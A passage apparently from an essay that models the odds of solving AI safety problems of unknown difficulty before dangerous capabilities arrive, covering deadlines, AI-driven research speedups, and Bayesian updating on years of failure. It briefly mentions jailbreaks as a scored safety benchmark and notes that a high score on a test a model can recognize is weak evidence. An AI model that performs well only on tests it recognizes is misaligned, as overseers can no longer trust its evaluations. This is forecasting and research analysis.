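When *w* is 0.5, all six ratios are equally likely. Their base-2 logarithms run from −2 to 3 and average 0.5, so the typical ratio is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and the typical wait is 14 years. The solution has a 33% chance of coming in time, but a planner who sees only the typical wait will conclude that it will come six years too late.

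A typical figure can also be falsely reassuring. When *w* is 0.2, the typical wait is 7.6 years, which meets the 8-year deadline, but the chance of success is only 53%. The typical wait passes 8 years when *w* is about 0.23, so a tiny increase in *w* around that point makes the plan look hopeless instead of safe, while the real chance stays at about 52%.

The essay *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns about this mistake for problems where nearly all the benefit comes from the final step, and adds that people who rely on a single estimate overrate what extra effort will achieve. If the team worked twice as fast, the typical wait would fall from 14 years to 7, and someone using only that figure would conclude that doubling the pace turns certain failure into certain success. Halving all six waits raises the chance of success only from 33% to 50%.

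Pooling the two kinds of problem does little harm if the planner keeps the whole range. For problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests treating every doubling of the required work as equally likely, between a lower bound *x* and an upper bound *y*. The chance of success by time *z* is then

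ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

With bounds of 2.5 and 80 years and a deadline of 8, this gives 34%, almost the same as the 33% from the six separate cases. The range contains five doublings, so each doubling of the deadline within it adds 20 percentage points. This smooth version is a useful check because, with only six cases, the probability jumps at a few dates. Both versions assume that a solution exists. If there is a 10% chance that none does, the 33% becomes 30%.

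### Three years without a solution

Suppose three years pass and the problem is still unsolved. This rules out the 2.5-year case and leaves five equally likely ones, three of them late, so *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Only the 5-year case can still meet the deadline, so the chance of success by year 8 falls to 20%. If the problem is still unsolved after five years, *w* is 0.75 and the chance of meeting the deadline is zero, because the next possible date is year 10.

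The problem itself hasn't become harder. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe a similar effect in groups of people, animals or machines. The members at highest risk tend to die or drop out first, so the group can show a very different pattern from any individual in it. Researchers working on many safety problems would likewise tend to solve the early ones first. Their progress would then seem to slow even if they were working as well as ever, because mostly late problems would be left.

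The drop from 33% to 20% is this large only because a sixth of the probability was placed at 2.5 years. The smooth version puts 5% before year 3, so its chance of success falls only from 34% to 30%. A real team should therefore lower its estimate much less after three years without a solution, unless it had a good reason to expect one by then.

### When the deadline moves

If capabilities also come early, and dangerous systems arrive in half the time, the deadline moves from 8 years to 4. Only the 2.5-year case meets it, so the chance of success at the start becomes (1 − *w*)/3. At *w* = 0.5, it falls from 33% to 17%. A team that learned of the new deadline after three years without a solution would have no chance left, because the next possible solution date is year 5.

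| *w* at the start | Deadline of 8 years | Deadline of 8 years, unsolved after 3 | Deadline of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 7% | 7% |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has already sped up by about this much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Speedups of 1.1 to 2.9, if they lasted for the whole period, would shorten the 8-year deadline to between 7.3 and 2.8 years. The estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. Anyone who already allowed for faster progress when choosing 8 years would double-count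 it by shortening the deadline again.

People can also push the deadline back. With a 10-year deadline, the chance of success at *w* = 0.5 would be 50%. But a partial slowdown may gain little time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons. The computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

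The deadline and the difficulty of the problem may also be linked. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 4 or 8 years. If the deadline doesn't depend on the kind of problem, the chance of success at *w* = 0.5 is 25%. But the same advance in AI might bring both dangerous capabilities and safety solutions early. If the deadline is 4 years whenever the problem is early and 8 whenever it is late, the chance falls to 17%, because the team gets the extra time only when it isn't enough.

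*beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this mistake with two puzzles. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. A coin toss decides which one you get. An attempt is worth less than $1 on average, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle you almost certainly can't solve. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success, about one half, gives $250 instead.

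### If AI speeds up both kinds of work

If AI makes safety research twice as fast as well, all six waits are halved along with the deadline, and the chance of success returns to 33%. More generally, if safety research becomes *a* times as fast and capabilities research *b* times as fast, the team can do

8 × a/b

years of safety work, at today's pace, before the deadline. A tenfold speedup of both leaves less than ten months on the calendar but doesn't change the chance of success.

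That assumes both speedups start at once. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two worlds in which they start two years apart. In the example, suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster after four years and safety research ten times faster after six. The remaining four years of capabilities work then take about five months, so the deadline arrives before safety research speeds up. The chance of success is 17% at *w* = 0.5. If safety research speeds up first, after four years, the team completes 24 years of work by the end of year 6. That is enough for every early problem and the easiest late one, so the chance is 67%.

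According to the essay, most capabilities research will probably speed up first. It rates five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research on how easily AI could speed them up, partly by averaging in ratings from AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.5 out of 10 and safety research 5.2. Safety research scored worst on feedback, because it is often hard to tell whether a result is real progress, but better on computing power, which it generally needs less of.

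The difference in computing power could matter a good deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI must make Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster to double overall progress, partly because they need computing power to test their ideas. A safety project that needs little computing power could in principle get more of that tenfold gain, which would make *a* larger than *b*. But AI would have to be as good at safety research as at improving models, and OpenAI warns that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace.

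The gain may also differ between early and late problems. Suppose the deadline is 4 years, and AI makes work on early problems ten times faster but doesn't help with late ones. The team then solves any early problem within a year, so the chance of success is 1 − *w*, or 50% at *w* = 0.5. Making AI even better at early problems can't raise that chance. The team could solve the easiest late problem in time only if AI made that work five times faster, and the hardest only if AI made it twenty times faster.

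Some late problems may be slow to solve because they require work outside a computer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. AI could speed up the design of both the virus and the vaccine without speeding up vaccination nearly as much. Chan, Winter and colleagues think defense is more likely to keep pace with attack in computer security, where most of the work is digital.

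### What evidence should move *w*?

Evidence should raise *w* only if it is more likely for a late problem than for an early one. In this example, a late problem is certain to go three years without a solution, and an early one has a two-thirds chance of doing so. Three years without a solution is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the problem is late. Multiplying even odds by 1.5 gives odds of 3 to 2, or *w* = 0.6.

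But a team can also fail because it chose a bad approach. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a researcher who can't tell whether the problem is hard or the approach is bad. Suppose a sound approach would solve an early problem in one year on average and a late one in ten, and *w*, the probability that the problem is late, starts at 0.5. If the team knows that its approach is sound, three years of failure raise *w* to 0.94. If the approach has only an even chance of being sound, they raise *w* to 0.62. After thirty years of failure with that approach, *w* falls back to 0.51, because by then the approach is almost certainly bad, and a bad approach would fail on an early problem too. The team learns more by trying different approaches. If two separate approaches, each with an even chance of being sound, fail for three years each, *w* rises to 0.73.

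It also matters whether the attempts are improving. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) models people who try repeatedly, and finds that small differences between them can determine whether they learn enough from each failure to make the next attempt better and faster, or stagnate. If a team's attempts keep getting better and faster, its failures should therefore raise *w* less than their number would suggest.

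A test that is easy to run and that people trust is a reason to lower *w*. Of the eleven goals in the historical table, two of the seven with such a test came late, as did all four without one. These proportions would put *w* at 0.29 for a problem with a test and 1 for a problem without one, but eleven cases are far too few to justify that confidence. A common small-sample correction adds one imaginary late case and one imaginary early case to each group. That gives 0.33 and 0.83, and the chance of success by year 8 becomes 44% with a test and 11% without. These figures probably still exaggerate the difference, because the rule was drawn from the same eleven cases used to estimate its effect.

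Some parts of safety research already have numerical scores, such as resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), one of the examples in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026). It is harder to score whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate experiments sooner than the design of good tests, which he groups with conceptual research. A high score on a test that the model can recognize is little reason to lower *w*.

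### Using the historical ratios

We can replace the invented ratios with those in the historical table, multiplying the team's 10 years by each one. The five early goals give waits of about 0.6, 2, 2.8, 5 and 8.4 years. The six late ones give 16, at least 19, at least 23, at least 33, 40 and about 100 years. Three of the late goals are unfinished, but their minimum waits already exceed the deadline, so it doesn't matter here how much longer they take.

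Four of the five early waits are under 8 years, so the chance of success within 8 years is (1 − *w*) × 4/5, or 40% at *w* = 0.5. With a 4-year deadline it is 30%. These chances are higher than with the invented ratios, but three years without a solution now change them more, because three of the five early waits are shorter than that. After those three years, *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.71 and the chance of success by year 8 falls to 14%.

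The probability also depends on which rows are used. If the team gave its estimate while asking for money, the closest matches are the four forecasts by Dostert, Simon and Brin, who were promoting their own work. None of those ratios would bring the solution within 8 years. Four cases are too few to justify a probability of zero, and the same small-sample correction gives 17%.

The table's six late goals and five early ones are a poor basis for setting *w* at 6/11, because most of the cases are famous errors. These cases probably also make the range of ratios too wide. A complete grading of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey would be a fairer source. It would probably add more ratios close to 1, and in this example even a perfectly accurate forecast, a ratio of 1, means the solution comes two years too late.
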